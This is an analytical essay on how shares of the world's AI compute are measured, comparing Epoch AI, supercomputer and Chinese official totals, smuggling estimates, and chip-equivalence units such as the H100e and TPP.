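# What counts as the world's AI compute when someone's share of it is measured

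## What is a share of world AI compute, and why does the total need defining?

AI compute is the part of the world's computing power (compute) that can train or run AI models at a useful speed. Training produces or improves a model, and running a model to produce answers or actions is called inference. Both consist largely of multiplying and adding long lists of numbers, and most of these calculations can be done at the same time. An accelerator is a chip that does a great many of them at once, while an ordinary processor (a CPU) does only a few.

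The most common accelerators are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which were first made to draw images on a screen. Researchers began using them for neural networks around 2010 to 2012, and Nvidia now sells versions made for data centers. Google has its own accelerator, the TPU, and Amazon has Trainium. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) puts the speed of a single Nvidia H100 at about a thousand trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Companies that train the largest models link thousands of such chips and run them as one machine. Compute in this sense is a capacity, like the rated output of a power station, and is separate from the amount of work the chips do in a given year.

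### Why people read compute as power

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) names three technical inputs to an AI system: data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, and one person's use of them doesn't leave less for others. A chip is a physical object, so its owner can stop other people from using it. Large collections of chips are also hard to hide, because they draw so much electricity, and anyone with access can count them. Only a handful of firms can make the most advanced chips. The paper gives these properties as reasons why governments could regulate AI through compute. Since nobody can count a rival's ideas, the same properties also make compute a convenient measure of how strong an AI company or country is.

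The gauge is useful only if more compute brings better AI, as it has so far. IAPS, a US think tank, reports in *Compute is a Strategic Resource* that compute and capability have been correlated for over a decade, but acknowledges that no one knows whether this will continue. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) estimate how many human workers a company's chips could match. They start from a projection that the largest AI company will have the equivalent of 100 million H100s by 2030. If each performs 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and 40% of that capacity is put to use, the fleet would perform roughly 10²³ useful operations per second. Estimates for one human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, so if AI systems got as much out of each operation as people do, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion human-equivalent workers. On that reasoning, an actor's share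 of compute is roughly its share of the world's artificial labor, provided that everyone's models are equally efficient.

The main weakness of this gauge is that a small share of compute does not prove an actor is harmless. Davidson and colleagues note that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls about threefold each year, so poorer groups can often match a frontier model one to two years later. Sastry and colleagues add that specialized systems, some with military uses, could be dangerous even with very little compute.

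### Who treats a large share as a warning

Much of the writing on AI compute treats it as a source of concentrated power without quantifying that concentration. AI Now Institute's *Computational Power and AI* (2023) described computing power as "profoundly monopolized at key points in the supply chain". *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, called control over compute "the central factor concentrating power in AI". *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes the mechanism as a loop in which compute allows better models, better models attract customers and developers, and the revenue pays for more chips.

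In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs describe uneven access to hardware as one way AI could let a single actor or small group irreversibly disempower most people. Their evidence includes the statement that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of global AI compute capacity. That figure describes the present, and they set no share at which the danger begins. Their definition would make any such threshold hard to set, because an actor must also use its power to disempower people and then entrench the result. A 2026 opinion piece in Fortune, aimed at the largest cloud companies, calls for "a ceiling on the power any single actor can extract". Its authors built Gonka, a decentralized network meant to make those companies "optional", so they have an interest in raising the alarm.

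Majority shares of AI compute appear mainly in fictional scenarios. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, the US president shuts down the five trailing American AI projects and has most of their compute sold to the leader, whose share of "the world's AI-relevant compute" rises from 20% to 50%. Soon afterwards, some of the people in charge fantasize about taking over the world, and the rest draw up rules to keep one another in check. In *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar imagines a merger that would give one company 60% of the compute used to train and run US AI systems. A president proposes to block the merger, but the proposal quietly fails.

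In *Elon Musk says xAI will have more AI compute than everyone else*, Tom's Hardware reported Musk's boast that his AI company, xAI, would have more AI compute than the rest of the world combined in less than five years.

None of these authors both names 50% as a danger line and defines the total it applies to. *AI 2027* comes closest, because Dean wrote a supplement to it that defines AI-relevant compute. A chip qualifies if it reaches about a quarter of the H100's processing performance and about a fifth of its performance per unit of chip area. But the 50% is only an event in the story, and nothing in the plot depends on the project having half of the world's compute rather than 45%. Hadshar's 60% refers to a national total, and Musk doesn't state what total his boast refers to.

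One half is still an appealing threshold because an actor with more than half of the total has more compute than everyone else combined, so no coalition of the others could match it. But if the others would never combine, the relevant measure is the actor's lead over its nearest rival. *AI 2027* gives that figure too: after the consolidation, the American project has five times the compute of its Chinese competitor. Unlike a majority share, this ratio can be calculated without a world total.

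Some people see a large share as desirable. Carnegie Endowment (2026) wants the democratic world to "collectively dominate the AI value chain", from natural resources to deployment. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, the supplement to a scenario about Europe's future, describes a policy to raise Europe's share from 5% to 15% by 2031. The argument for the policy is that foreign governments and companies hesitate to cut off a continent that owns a meaningful part of the world's compute. People who want a share to rise need a defined total as much as people who fear it.

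### The share as a fraction

Write A for the compute that an actor holds and T for the world total. The actor's share is

s = A / T

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, out of a total of about 20 million. Its share was therefore 5/20, or 25%.

A percentage of world AI compute is incomplete unless its total, T, is stated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, gives Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle a combined 71% at the end of 2025. If three of the five already had over two-thirds, as Stead and Hobbs write, Meta and Oracle would share only the remaining four points or so. But Dean put Meta alone at 13% a year earlier, so these figures can hardly all use the same total. Estimates of China's share also vary with what is counted. Europe 2031 points out that it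 is about 5% if one adds up the chips' operations per second and 11.5% if one adds up the electric power they draw, while IAPS cites 15% for a total made up of AI supercomputers.

### What happens when a category goes in or comes out

Most disputes about T are about whether some category of chips belongs in it. Suppose that the category is x times as large as the existing total, and that the actor holds a fraction p of it. Adding the category raises the total from T to T + xT and the actor's compute from A to A + pxT. Dividing the second by the first, and cancelling T, gives the new share:

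s′ = (s + px) / (1 + x)

This is a weighted average of the old share and the actor's share of the new category. The change from the old share is

s′ − s = x(p − s) / (1 + x)

which is positive only if p is greater than s. An actor's share rises when people start counting something of which it has more than its usual portion, and falls when they count something of which it has less. It may own a great many of the added chips and still lose ground. Take the United States, which has 72% in Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate of where the compute sold since 2022 ended up. Add a category one-tenth as large as that total, a quarter of it American, and the US share drops to (0.72 + 0.025) / 1.1, or 67.7%.

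How large must an addition be to bring a majority holder down to exactly half? Setting s′ to 0.5 gives s + px = 0.5 + 0.5x, and so

x = (s − 0.5) / (0.5 − p)

For the US share of 0.72 and a category of which Americans hold a quarter, x is 0.22 / 0.25, or 0.88. A quarter is a reasonable guess for goods that spread around the world in proportion to income, since no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP, as Hadshar notes. The uncounted chips would then have to amount to 88% of everything already counted. The answer depends heavily on p:

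| US share of the added category (p) | Size of addition that brings 72% down to 50% (x) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.44 |
| 10% | 0.55 |
| 25% | 0.88 |
| 40% | 2.20 |
| 50% or more | no addition is large enough |

The first row gives the minimum size a category must have to remove the majority. Even a category with no American chips must be 44% as large as the existing total to do this, so including or excluding a category worth 5% or 10% of the total cannot change whether the United States has more than half. It could easily change the result for an actor at 52%, for whom the minimum is 4%. If several categories are added together, x is their combined size and p is the actor's share of that combined size.

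The same equation also applies to an actor whose share is below half and might rise to it, but p must then be above one half. Google, at 25%, would reach 50% if the existing count had missed a category half as large as the counted total, or another 10 million H100-equivalents, and every chip in it was Google's.

Taking a category out reverses the signs. If the category makes up a fraction x of the existing total and the actor holds a fraction p of it, the share that remains is

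s′ = (s − px) / (1 − x)

and it rises only if p is less than s. Remove a tenth of the total, a quarter of it American, and the US share goes from 72% to 0.695 / 0.9, or 77.2%. A removal brings a majority holder down to half when

x = (s − 0.5) / (p − 0.5)

which requires a category of which the actor holds more than half. If Americans held 90% of it, the category would have to be 55% of the total. For an actor below half, a removal helps if the chips belong mostly to others: Google would reach 50% if half of the total dropped out and none of the lost chips were Google's.

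### Matching the numerator to the total

A chip can be owned by one company, used by another and located in a country where neither is based. Suppose Microsoft owns an accelerator in Sweden and rents it to OpenAI. The chip counts toward Microsoft's share if compute is assigned by ownership, OpenAI's if by use and Sweden's if by location. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* explains that Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their compute, so such cases are common. The numerator and the total have to use the same basis. If Microsoft gets credit for the chip as its owner and OpenAI as its user, the chip is counted twice in the numerators but once in the total, and the shares can add up to more than 100%.

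The rule also applies to every other restriction, and it is easy to break without noticing. In *AI 2027*, the United States has about 70% of AI-relevant compute, but the merged project gets only 50% because the other 20% is scattered among small clusters, tied up in critical applications or too hard to secure. The 50% is correct as a share of all AI-relevant compute, but the project's share of the compute that anyone could gather into a single project is higher, because the same exclusions must then apply to foreign chips. If the same proportion of those chips (two-sevenths) were excluded, the foreign 30% would shrink to about 21%. The project would then hold 50 parts in 71, or about 70%, the same as the US share of all AI-relevant compute.

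## What do the published totals count?

Six published totals are in common use. Epoch AI produces four of them: a tally of chips sold, a breakdown of those chips by owner, an estimate of which countries they ended up in, and a list of large data centers. Pilz and co-authors collected a dataset of large AI machines for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under China's industry ministry, publishes a much broader total that includes ordinary servers.

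| Total | What goes in | What stays out | Date | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, chip sales | Data-center AI chips from six designers | Gaming and car chips, smaller designers, older chips | End of 2025: about 20 million H100e | By designer only |
| Epoch AI, chip owners | The same sales, assigned to buyers | Smuggled chips (in the headline figure), rented compute as a separate category | End of 2025 | Google 25%, five hyperscalers 71%, China just over 5% |
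| Epoch AI, chip imports | Chips by country of destination, plus China's own production | Compute rented from abroad | 2022 to 2026 | US 72%, China about 10% |
| Epoch AI, data centers | Large sites, mostly American and mostly opened since 2024 | Small, older and undiscovered sites | December 2026 | None for the world; covers about 46% of it |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | Known large AI machines | 80% to 90% of world capacity | Early 2025 | US 75%, China 15% |
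| CAICT | Ordinary servers, AI servers and supercomputers | Not limited to AI | End of 2023 | US 32%, China 26% |

### Chips sold, and who bought them

Chip designers rarely publish how many units they ship, so the sales tally starts from revenue. For Nvidia, Epoch AI takes each quarter's revenue from AI hardware, splits it among chip models and divides by an estimated price per chip. For the other designers, it uses more mixed evidence, including a disclosure from Amazon, analysts' estimates of Huawei's volumes, and the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies Google with its TPUs. The tally now covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and two Chinese designers, Huawei and Cambricon. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip sales*, it generally goes back to 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the rest. It excludes Nvidia's gaming cards and its chips for self-driving cars.

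Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips through October 2025, not counting China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. A Blackwell chip has about 2.5 times the capacity of an H100, so if Huang's numbers are exact, Epoch AI's tally is short by roughly 850,000 H100-equivalents overall. Google accounts for about 9% of Nvidia's data-center revenue. If it owns the same fraction of the missing chips, its share of the world total drops from 25% to about 24.4%.

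The omission of smaller chip designers probably matters about as much. Epoch AI tracks only the largest designers, whose chips provide the large majority of the world's AI compute. If the others added 5% to the total and Google owned none of their chips, Google's share would fall to 23.8%.

The date can matter more than either. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported a world total of just over 15 million in January 2026, but the total for the end of 2025 is now about 20 million. The earlier count used Nvidia revenue data only through October, so it missed most of a quarter's sales. Quarterly shipments have grown since then. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at 2 million H100-equivalents, about a tenth of the end-2025 total.

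Epoch AI converts sales into ownership by assigning each chip to the company that controls it, without applying strict legal tests. It credits Google with all the TPUs sold through 2025 and Amazon with all the Trainium chips. Nvidia's customers are harder to separate. Nvidia has disclosed that around half of its data-center revenue comes from its four or five largest customers, and Epoch AI divides this amount using analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending. It attributes 21% of Nvidia's 2025 data-center revenue to Microsoft, about 13% to Meta, about 9% each to Amazon and Google, and 7% to 8% to Oracle. These are informed guesses, particularly for Oracle, which few analysts cover.

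Epoch AI calculates that the five hyperscalers' combined share of the world total rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Chinese companies own about 5% and xAI about 3%. The remaining fifth or so is classed as "Other", which has no full breakdown. Its largest component is probably the neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that specialize in AI. It also includes state-backed projects outside the US, businesses that buy their own chips, and research laboratories.

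The owners data doesn't break down that fifth, so it gives only a minimum share for American companies as a group. Epoch AI thinks CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, probably had more compute than xAI at the end of 2025. Adding 3% for each of them to the hyperscalers' 71% brings American ownership to at least 77%.

### Chips by country

The imports data, released in October 2026, instead tracks where the chips went. Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory, and customs records show where they go next. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes this method. Chips that China makes for itself don't cross a border, so Epoch AI adds figures for domestic production. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that, by this count, 72% of the compute acquired since 2022 ended up in the United States and about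 10% in China.

This 72% is the share of compute located in the United States, whoever owns it, so it isn't comparable to the hyperscalers' 71%, which is the share five companies own. The proper comparison is with the 77% or more that American companies own, which suggests that the United States has less compute on its soil than its companies control worldwide.

This gap is larger than it looks because the two shares are for different dates. 何 also reports that the United States took 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, so its cumulative share was rising. According to Epoch AI, world capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the stock would have grown from 20 million H100-equivalents to about 32 million in those six months. To finish at 72% after receiving 78% of the added 12 million, the United States must have held about 68% by location at the end of 2025. Its share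 by ownership was then at least 77%. This estimate assumes that the imports data and the sales data cover the same chips, which is only approximately true.

### Why China has 5% in one count and 10% in another

Both the higher and the lower figure include Huawei's chips, which overtook Nvidia's as China's main source of new compute during 2025. The version of the owners data behind the 5% did not cover Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer. That omission may explain a little of the difference between the figures, but smuggling can explain much more.

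US export controls prohibit Nvidia from selling its best chips to China without a license. Smugglers bring some in anyway, usually through companies in other countries. In Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), Juniewicz estimates the amount in two ways. One starts from indictments and press investigations, which describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips. The two largest cases involve the server maker Supermicro, with about 141,000, and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, with about 111,000. Juniewicz reduces the total to allow for errors in the allegations, then scales it up, assuming that investigators detect between 10% and 80% of all smuggling. The resulting median estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents.

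The other method starts with dealers in China, where reselling controlled chips is legal and journalists have interviewed dealers. It multiplies the estimated number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells, which gives about 700,000. Combining the two methods' estimates gives a median of 660,000 through the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

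The formula for adding a category to the total doesn't apply here, because Nvidia sold these chips to someone and the world total already includes them. In the owners data most of them presumably sit under "Other". Correcting the error moves them from one owner to another and leaves T at 20 million:

| Smuggled chips (H100e) | Percentage points moved to China | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | just over 5% |
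| 290,000 | 1.5 | about 7% |
| 660,000 | 3.3 | 8% to 9% |
| 1.6 million | 8 | about 13% |

China's share would reach 10% if a little over 900,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled in, which is above the median estimate but well inside the range. Google's 25% share and the five hyperscalers' 71% stay the same however many chips were smuggled, provided those chips came from other companies' purchases.

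Customs records can reveal some of this traffic. Chinese importers have less reason to hide the chips from their own customs officers than from American ones, and the records from the two ends of a trade route don't always match. Juniewicz points out in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. In the Supermicro case, $2.5 billion bought about 141,000 H100-equivalents. At the same price, the $3.2 billion discrepancy would buy about 180,000, or a little over a quarter of the median estimate. Trade data is therefore good evidence of large-scale smuggling, but this route accounts for only part of it.

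*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a newer report from the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. The 15 million H100-equivalents in the January count needed a little over 10 gigawatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would power around 2 million. That is above the top of Epoch AI's range, but it includes most of 2026, when the world's stock more than doubled. It is 4% or 5% of the total, not far from Epoch AI's 3%.

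Nanos and colleagues also believe that the largest source of smuggled chips is re-export from the United States. If so, some chips that the customs method places in the United States are really in China, and correcting this would lower the US share and raise China's. Even at Epoch AI's upper limit, with every smuggled chip wrongly placed in the United States, the US share would fall by 8 points, from 72% to 64%, and would still be a clear majority.

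If the purpose is to measure what an actor can do, smuggled chips should count toward China's share, since a chip runs just as fast whether or not it was imported legally. The practical argument for leaving them out is that smuggling is much harder to estimate than legal sales, which company accounts pin down fairly closely. The highest plausible figure for smuggling is more than five times the lowest, so a legal test that relied on it would lead to repeated disputes. One workable compromise is to publish China's share both with and without smuggled chips. The owners explorer now does roughly this, with smuggled chips as a separate category that users can switch on.

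The 5% and the 10% also leave out the compute that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Those chips count toward the cloud company's total in the owners data and toward the host country's total in the imports data.

### Lists of large sites

A researcher can look for the buildings that house AI chips instead of following the chips from the factory. Epoch AI finds large AI data centers through news reports, permits and satellite images. It estimates a site's electric power from the cooling equipment on and around the buildings, then estimates how many chips that power could run. Because this evidence comes from actual sites rather than sales, it can show when a data center begins to operate.

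The difficulty is that Epoch AI's data center totals cover only part of the world's compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* began with 13 American sites that held about 15% of it. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three*, reported in August that the list had grown to more than 60 sites with about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the world's deployed compute. By mid-September, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* listed 86 sites and put their share at 44%. By December 3 the estimate was 46%, with a 90% range from 30% to 79%.

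The list includes data centers still under construction if building work has begun and completion looks likely. The coverage percentage is meant to describe deployed capacity only, but it appears to include some unfinished capacity. Liang attributes the 12 million to sites in operation and under construction together. If 12 million were 27% of the world total, that total would be 44 million, but growth of 2.6-fold a year from 20 million gives only about 35 million by the end of July. Counting unfinished capacity would explain the difference, but so would an upward revision of the world total. Until the cause is known, the 12 million is not a reliable numerator for anyone's share of working compute.

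Incomplete coverage also limits what a list like this can show about an actor's share. Suppose the list covers a fraction c of the world's compute and an actor owns a fraction q of the listed compute. The actor's true share is between cq, if it owns none of the unlisted compute, and cq + (1 − c), if it owns all of it. With c at 46%, owning every listed site would guarantee an actor only 46% of the world's compute. The list cannot show that anyone has a majority unless it actually covers more than half of the world's compute.

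Epoch AI's data center dataset is also not a fair sample to extrapolate from. Its sites are mostly American, though it includes smaller ones abroad to improve the global balance. It leaves out most data centers that opened before 2024 and has trouble covering sites below 100 megawatts and places that don't publish permits. China's three sites among the world's top 60 are therefore a poor guide to its share of compute.

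The same caution applies to the most widely quoted national shares, 75% for the United States and 15% for China. They come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, whose dataset lists about 500 machines from 2019 to 2025. A machine qualified if it had at least 1% of the performance of the largest AI supercomputer at the time. Its compilers estimate that the dataset covered only 10% to 20% of world capacity in early 2025. At 15% coverage, the true American share could be anywhere from 11% to 96% under the limits above, so the 75% figure is informative only if the machines in the dataset resemble those missing from it.

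Sources that repeat these figures tend to omit the qualifications and present a share of one incomplete list as a share of the world's compute. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's newsletter, says the United States controls "about 75% of global frontier AI compute" and China 15%. 何 dates the 75% to the end of 2025.

The Federal Reserve (2026), which also uses Epoch AI's data, warns that the Chinese figures cover only verified systems and are lower bounds. China's true share could still be below 15%, because the total is incomplete too. If the list misses proportionally more of everyone else's machines than of China's, it overstates China's share. That is probably what happened here, since fuller counts based on sales and customs records put the share between 5% and 10%. Some of the difference may reflect a real decline, however, because China's share has been falling.

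### Chinese official figures

Chinese government bodies publish statistics on *suanli*, which translates as "computing power" and includes far more than AI chips. CAICT's total has three parts: general-purpose servers, "intelligent" computing on AI accelerators, and supercomputers. CAICT put the world's computing infrastructure at about 910 billion billion operations per second at the end of 2023, measured in 32-bit arithmetic, with 32% in the United States and 26% in China. Intelligent computing made up only about a third of China's total at the end of 2024, according to official figures. A country's rank by such a measure depends heavily on its web servers, bank computers and government data centers.

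This breadth alone probably can't explain why the two countries come out so close. Suppose that AI chips are also a third of the world total in CAICT's data, and that the United States has 72% of them. They would contribute 24 of the 32 percentage points in the US share. The other 8 points would have to come from the remaining two-thirds of the total, so the United States would have only 12% of the world's ordinary servers and supercomputers. That is implausibly low for the home of the largest cloud companies. CAICT must also be dividing the AI chips more evenly than Epoch AI does, or converting them into a common unit very differently. The year matters too, since the United States has gained share since 2023.

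A total this broad can reasonably be used to measure how digitized an economy is, or how much computing a state could call on for all purposes. It is a poor test of power through AI, because most of the hardware in it cannot run a large model at a useful speed. Using it would cut the United States' share from 72% to 32%, a bigger change than any correction to the AI totals, and would remove its majority with no change in who owns the AI chips.

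### Two shares that need a total

Stead and Hobbs state that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of global AI compute, but no figure in these datasets matches that claim exactly. The closest is an April 2026 Epoch AI headline, "Five hyperscalers now own over two-thirds of global AI compute", which refers to the 71% and also includes Meta and Oracle. Someone may have dropped those two names but kept the fraction. The claim may instead come from the general cloud market, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the three largest companies. A share of cloud revenue would be a different quantity, since it includes ordinary web hosting and leaves out the chips Google uses for its own products.

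By Epoch AI's data, the claim of "over two-thirds" is too high. Meta and Oracle together accounted for about a fifth of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2025 and somewhat less before that. Nvidia's chips make up more than half of the world's AI compute, so these two companies must hold at least 9% of the total, which leaves at most 62% for the other three. If Nvidia's share is nearer three-quarters, the three have about 57%. Together they would still hold a majority, but by a much smaller margin than the claim implies.

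US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's forecast that the United States will have 80% of the world's AI compute by 2028 is also easier or harder to meet depending on which total is used. American companies already owned at least 77% at the end of 2025, so the increase by ownership would be small. The increase would also be small if only new chips were counted, since the United States received 78% of them in early 2026. Reaching 80% of all compute by location is harder. The country's cumulative share is 72%, and it would stay below 80% if the country kept receiving 78% of new chips. With the world's stock growing 2.6-fold a year, the United States would need about 83% of all new compute from mid-2026 to reach 80% by the start of 2028, or about 81% to reach it by the end of that year.

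## In what unit should different chips be added together?

Epoch AI's total of 20 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025 combines about two dozen chip models. One of them, Google's small TPU v5e, performs about 390 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, while Nvidia's B300 performs about 5,000 trillion. Counting each as one chip would treat them as equal, so a world total needs a conversion rate between them. The choice of rate affects each owner's share because owners hold very different mixtures of chips, and it changes China's and Google's shares the most.

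### How the H100-equivalent works

A chip stores each number in a fixed count of binary digits, or bits. Numbers with fewer bits are less precise, but a chip can usually process twice as many of them when their length is halved. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* compares chips by their peak speed on 8-bit numbers. For n chips of one model,

H100e = n × (chip's peak dense 8-bit operations per second) / (H100's peak dense 8-bit operations per second)

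The H100's figure is 1,979 trillion. Google's TPU v7 reaches 4,614 trillion, so it counts as 2.33 H100s. "Dense" means that the chip does every multiplication. Some chips can skip zeros that fall in a regular pattern, and their makers often advertise this "sparse" speed, which is typically double the dense one. Using the sparse figure for Nvidia and the dense one for Google would double Nvidia's apparent capacity.

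Epoch AI chose the H100 as its unit because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. It compares chips by their 8-bit speeds because it believes the major labs now use 8-bit numbers widely for both training and inference. Its 2024 estimate of who owned the most compute used 16-bit speeds, and the Federal Reserve uses them for AI clusters. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit makes little difference as long as a chip and the H100 are compared in the same format, since most chips run 8-bit numbers exactly twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

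A few chips get no extra speed from 8-bit numbers. Where a chip has no 8-bit support, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit speed instead, so it scores half what it would in a 16-bit comparison. The TPU v4 supports 8-bit numbers but runs no faster with them, so it counts as 0.14 of an H100 in the 8-bit unit and would count as 0.28 in a 16-bit one. Google has bought about 260,000 TPU v4s since late 2022, so using the 8-bit unit lowers their combined count by about 36,000 H100e, or 0.2% of the world total.

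Huawei's Ascend 910C matters more. Huawei publishes no 8-bit speed for it, so *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) assumes that it is double the 16-bit speed, as it is on the older 910B. On that assumption, a 910C counts as 0.77 of an H100. If the chip were no faster at 8-bit than at 16-bit, it would count as only 0.40, and China's total would fall by about 240,000 H100e. China's share at the end of 2025 would drop from just over 5% to about 4%.

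### Five chips in several units

The US government's export controls use a related measure, total processing performance (TPP). It multiplies a chip's peak speed by the length of the numbers it is working on, and takes the highest result among the formats the chip supports:

TPP = largest value of (trillions of operations per second × bits per number)

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. For the H100 this is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 with 8-bit numbers, and almost the same with 16-bit numbers (989 × 16 = 15,824). Switching to shorter numbers therefore raises a chip's TPP only if its speed more than doubles when the length halves. The B300 performs 15,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, three times its 8-bit rate, so its TPP is 60,000. It counts as 3.8 H100s by TPP,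 compared with 2.5 by 8-bit speed.

The table below compares five chips. Memory is how much data the chip can hold close to its processor, and memory bandwidth is how fast it can read that data. The power and price figures are from Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The speed and memory figures are published specifications, apart from analysts' estimates for the Ascend.

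| Chip | 8-bit operations (trillion/s) | H100e | TPP | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Rated power (W) | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 1 | 15,832 | 80 | 3.35 | 700 | $25,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 0.15 | 2,368 | 96 | 4.0 | 400 | $12,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | 5,000 | 2.53 | 60,000 | 288 | 8.0 | 1,400 | $43,000 |
| Google TPU v7 | 4,614 | 2.33 | 36,912 | 192 | 7.4 | 960 | $12,000 |
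| Huawei Ascend 910C | 1,500 to 1,600 | 0.77 | about 12,600 | 128 | 3.2 | 700 | $20,000 |

The H20 is an exception, with 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but 119% of its memory bandwidth. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* explains that Nvidia weakened the H20 to meet US export limits. At the time, those limits restricted arithmetic speed but not memory bandwidth, so Nvidia could cut speed without cutting bandwidth.

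### When memory matters more than arithmetic

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's weights (the numbers set by training) from memory and do about two operations with each weight.

A chip serving a model with 70 billion weights to a single user has to read every weight for each token, which is 70 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight. An H100 can read 70 gigabytes about 48 times per second and an H20 about 57 times, so those are the most tokens per second each can produce. Each token takes only 140 billion operations, which an H100 could do 14,000 times per second and an H20 2,100 times, so both processors spend nearly all their time waiting for memory. The H20 is about a fifth faster at this task, although it counts for less than a sixth as much in H100-equivalents.

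Serving many users at once changes the result, because the chip can read each weight once and use it for all of them. By the same calculation, the H20 reaches the limit of its processing speed at about 37 simultaneous users. The H100 overtakes it at about 44 and keeps gaining until it has nearly seven times the output. This simplified calculation leaves out the data stored for each user's conversation, which the chip must also read from memory, and including it would favor the H20. Training also handles large amounts of data at once, and Epoch AI regards its H100e conversions as most accurate for training because processing speed is usually the constraint there.

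The H200 shows the same limitation. It counts as exactly 1 H100e because it has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100, but it has more bandwidth and more memory (141 gigabytes compared with 80). You et al. combine the two chips in one sales figure, partly because Nvidia never separated them.

Prices are some evidence that the H100-equivalent undervalues chips like the H20. At the prices in the table, Chinese companies paid about $80,000 per H100e for the H20, while buyers elsewhere paid $25,000 for an H100. The Chinese companies may have been paying for the H20's memory, but they also had few legal alternatives, so we can't infer from the price how much the memory was worth.

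### How far the unit moves a share

Epoch AI's January 2026 sales data list the number of chips of each model, so one can total the same fleet in different units. They run to about the end of October 2025 for Nvidia and Google. The first column of percentages below covers Huawei's Ascends and the Nvidia models made for the Chinese market (the A800, H800 and H20). The last column covers Google's TPUs plus 9% of Nvidia's chips, assuming Google bought the same mix of Nvidia models as everyone else. The memory rows use published specifications for each model and are rougher than the rest.

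| Unit | Chips made for China | Google's TPUs | Google in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 14% | 27% | 31% |
| 8-bit or 16-bit operations | 6% | 17% | 23% |
| TPP | 6% | 16% | 22% |
| Memory size | 14% | 10% | 16% |
| Memory bandwidth | 14% | 12% | 18% |
| Rated power | 12% | 16% | 22% |
| Price | 15% | 7% | 14% |

Google's share more than doubles from the bottom row to the top, but it is well below half in every row. Its 23% share by operations is slightly below the usual 25% because of the earlier cut-off. The chips made for China have between 6% and 15%. Their share is lowest when measured by arithmetic speed, as expected, because the export controls restrict it.

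**Number of chips** is the easiest unit to understand, and sales reports often use it. It inflates the share of companies that buy many small chips, such as Google, which has over 2 million TPU v5e's, each worth a fifth of an H100. Counting chips can even reverse a ranking. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* reports estimates from the market research firm IDC that Nvidia shipped 2.2 million cards in China and Huawei about 812,000. If all the Nvidia cards had been H20s and all the Huawei cards 910Cs, Huawei would have supplied nearly twice as much 8-bit capacity.

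**Memory size** determines which models a group of chips can hold. The weights of a model with 1.6 trillion parameters take up 800 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, which fits on three B300s but would completely fill ten H100s. Memory size is a weaker measure of total strength, because memory beyond what the model and its users need doesn't make anything run faster.

An outsider can estimate a site's **power** without knowing which chips are inside, but measuring compute by power gives inefficient chips too much weight. Per kilowatt, a TPU v7 provides 2.4 H100e, a B300 1.8, a 910C 1.1 and an H20 less than 0.4. This is why Europe 2031 could put China's share at 5% by operations and 11.5% by power. Rated chip power is also only about half of what a data center draws, so totals in chip watts and site watts differ by a factor of about two.

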